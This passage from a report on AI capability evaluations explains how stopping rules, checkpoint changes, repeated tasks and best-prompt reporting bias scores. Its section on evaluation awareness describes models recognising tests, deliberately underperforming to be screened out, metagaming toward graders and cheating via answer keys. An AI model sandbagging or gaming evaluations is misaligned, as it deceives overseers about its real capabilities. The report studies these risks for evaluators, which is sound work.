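Developers often keep training a model while evaluators are testing it. AISI tested two *checkpoints*, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had several checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its tests. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it gave results for the one it was told was representative of the launch version. Models also change after release. OpenAI warned in the preview system card for GPT-5.6 that its comparison scores came from recent snapshots of older models and might differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

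Testing an early checkpoint will usually understate the released model's capability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, that earlier checkpoints are often less capable. Testing early can also overstate capability if later safety training removes some ability.

Suppose the evaluators screen a checkpoint with a success rate of 0.15, and the released version has a rate of 0.20. A stopped score of 0.074 then understates the released version's rate by 0.126. If the checkpoint passes and the evaluators run the 80 deep runs on the released version, the pooled score averages 0.200. This matches the released version's rate only because checkpoints that pass have above-average screen results by chance, which happens to offset the checkpoint's lower success rate.

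Screening each new checkpoint helps if a single pass is enough for promotion. Three checkpoints, each with a rate of 0.15, would all fail about 7% of the time, compared with 40% for one. Three checkpoints at 0.02 would trigger an unnecessary deep evaluation only about 2% of the time. But if only the latest screen counts, a later failure can cancel an earlier pass, and the chance of a stop returns to 40%. The developer also needs a result for the version it releases. Final tests on that version are feasible, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that at least one developer ran them.

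### Runs are independent

Good tasks take a lot of work to write, so evaluators often run a few of them several times. The FrontierMath part of McFadyen and colleagues' study used 12 tasks, with five attempts at each under each condition. Those 60 attempts per condition contain less information than 60 attempts at different tasks, because a model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again.

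Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent runs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. Suppose a model can solve a quarter of the tasks in some area of hacking. It succeeds on 60% of its attempts at those and never on the others, so its overall success rate is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. Then

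ρ = (0.25 × 0.60² − 0.15²) / (0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53

With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.53 between runs on the same task, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.53 ≈ 3.1. Sixty runs on 12 tasks therefore carry about as much information as 19 independent runs, and a 20-run screen of four tasks carries about as much as six.

Luck affects the screen's result more when there are fewer effective runs. If evaluators pick the four tasks at random, they stop this model 45% of the time, and its average score after a stop is 0.026, about a third of the score with independent runs. If the deep evaluation uses new tasks, the unconditional bias is −0.045, almost double the original.

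Repeated tasks affect significance tests even more. With independent runs, a model with a true success rate of exactly 0.15 has only a 3.9% chance of getting no successes in 20, the result that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's exact test requires. If the 20 runs repeat just four tasks, the chance rises to 32%, mostly because all four may happen to be tasks the model can't solve.

If the deep evaluation repeats the screen's four tasks, using its results alone no longer avoids bias. Models that pass the screen have usually been given tasks that happen to be easier for them, and they have the same advantage in the deep runs. A promoted model's deep runs then average 0.236 instead of 0.15.

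None of this matters if the developer cares only about those four tasks, since repeated runs measure success on them well. But a capability threshold normally covers a whole area of skill. The simplest remedy is to run 20 randomly chosen tasks once each, which makes the runs independent. If that isn't possible, the analysis has to treat runs as grouped within tasks, as the hierarchical model in optstop does. Pilditch also requires tasks to be run in random order, since an evaluation that starts with the easy ones and stops early will give too high a score.

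### The score doesn't react to the test

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model may detect that it is being evaluated. If it then underperforms on purpose, its low score can end the testing. Automated screens may be especially easy to recognise because they often repeat the same format.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models are starting to cheat more and to recognise when they are being evaluated. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, looked for signs that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised evaluations. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that 16% of the model's samples mentioned being in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the lower figure isn't clearly an improvement. A model may still suspect that it is being tested just as often, even if it mentions this less.

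OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the task. A model can metagame by considering what a grader would reward, without deciding whether it is in a test, so counting explicit remarks about being tested will miss some cases. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-6 Astra system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

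This evidence mostly concerns alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave. It doesn't show that current models fail capability tests on purpose, or how often they would. But even occasional deliberate failure could make a screen much more likely to exclude a capable model. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 0.30 recognises one screen in ten and deliberately fails every run in it. Its chance of being screened out rises from 3.5% to 13%. A longer screen would reduce the risk of failing by bad luck, but it could not bring the total below 10%, because the model would still fail every run in the screens it recognises.

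Cheating has the opposite effect if the grader misses it. A model that finds the answer key will score too high on the screen and go on to the deep evaluation, where experts may notice the cheating. This wastes money but doesn't falsely clear the model.

If a model deliberately underperforms in every run, no statistical method can recover its true success rate. Random promotion would help if the deep evaluation differs enough from the screen that the model does not recognise it too. Reading transcripts of failed screens might also reveal attempts that the model abandoned for no good reason.

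### Evaluators report one result, chosen in advance

Evaluators usually try several prompts or set-ups, and they may publish only the best score. Part of that score is luck, so it tends to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that it affects even a choice between two options.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect in language models. They used two automatic methods to search for better prompts for 11 openly available models, then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate questions about mathematics and law. The simplest way to report the outcome is to publish the highest score any prompt got on those questions. That score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average, depending on the subject and search method. The largest average error for a single search budget was 5.2 points.

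Zhang and colleagues' own method, SIREN, splits the questions in half at random, using one half to weight the shortlisted prompts and the other to score them. It repeats this ten times and averages the results. Its average errors were between −0.20 and +0.08 points. It also correctly identified whether the search had improved on the default prompt in 167 of 176 cases, compared with 109 for the simple method. The comparison favours SIREN somewhat because Zhang and colleagues measured every method against a target based on SIREN's own weighting rule.

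The error can be much larger in a 20-run screen. If evaluators try five equally good prompts on a model with a true rate of 0.15, using 20 new runs for each, the best score averages 0.246, which is 0.096 too high. This overstatement is larger than the understatement after a stop in the original example.

Picking the best score does work well for deciding which models to promote. For this model, all five prompts fall short of the cut-off only about 1% of the time, and a model at 0.02 is promoted by mistake about 3.5% of the time. Trying several prompts is also good elicitation when some of them are better than others. The drawback is that five screens take 100 runs, as many as the full evaluation in the worked example. Developers who do this should use the best score only for the decision, then report new runs with the winning prompt. Those runs average 0.15, while pooling them with the winning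 screen gives about 0.170.

A best-of-five score can also mean that the model gets five attempts at each task and passes if any of them succeeds. A model that succeeds on 15% of independent attempts would be expected to score about 56%. This score measures the chance of at least one success in five attempts, which may be the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry, so it isn't a biased estimate of the 15% rate. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that such scores don't belong on the same scale as single-attempt scores, and that a score published without its budget measures the budget as much as the model.

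### Whether published reports reveal the rule

Readers could correct for some of these errors if developers published enough detail. The STREAM standard is useful for checking whether they do. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover reports of chemical and biological benchmarks, but not red-teaming or studies with human participants.

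Several reporting criteria cover the information a reader needs here. A report should state which scores would rule a capability in or out and whether the developer chose them before the test. It should also give the model version, number of tasks and runs, elicitation methods and token limit. Developers should say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, whether they registered this in advance, and how long their staff had to consider the results before release.

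McCaslin and colleagues illustrate STREAM's criterion on scores with an invented report that contains a screening rule. Under this rule, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills, and a score of 60% or more requires further testing. But a report could meet all of STREAM's criteria and still omit how large the next stage would have been, how often anyone looked at the results, and whether someone overrode the rule.

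Readers could not have reconstructed a stopping rule from the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to all three, though they came out before it. There were seven criteria that no report met, including those on full elicitation details and on what would have changed the conclusion. The best-documented o3 test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and the best Gemini test met 5 of 19.

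A screen for improvement can miss a real gain if it uses an easier version of a test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

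Reporting has improved in some ways since then. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI shows how performance changes with the amount of reasoning instead of giving a single score. This helps readers judge whether a low score reflects a small budget. To work out how a low score affected the decision to stop, they would still need to know the cut-off, the planned runs and the number of set-ups tried.

### How large the errors are

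The sizes below are for a model with a true success rate of 0.15 in the screen, unless the table gives another rate. When none of these problems occurs, the model's average score after a stop is 0.076 too low and its unconditional bias is −0.025.

| Assumption | How it fails in the example | Effect on the score | Size | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is fixed and known | Evaluators also stop after 10 runs without a success | Too low | 0.102 too low after a stop; unconditional bias −0.039 | Confidence sequences |
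| Elicitation stays the same | A larger budget raises the success rate to 0.27 | Too low | 0.196 too low after a stop; unconditional bias −0.088 | A screen with the full budget per attempt |
| The model stays the same | The released version has a rate of 0.20 | Usually too low | 0.126 too low after a stop | New tests on the released version |
| Runs are independent | Four tasks, five runs each | Too low after a stop, too high after promotion | 0.124 too low after a stop; unconditional bias −0.045 if the deep tasks are new | More tasks with one run each; analysis that groups runs by task |
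| The score doesn't react to the test | A model at 0.30 deliberately fails one screen in ten | Too low, or too high if the model cheats | Chance of a stop rises from 3.5% to 13% | No statistical correction; random promotion may help |
| Evaluators report one result, chosen in advance | They publish the best of five equally good prompts | Too high | 0.096 too high | New runs with the chosen prompt; split-sample methods such as SIREN |
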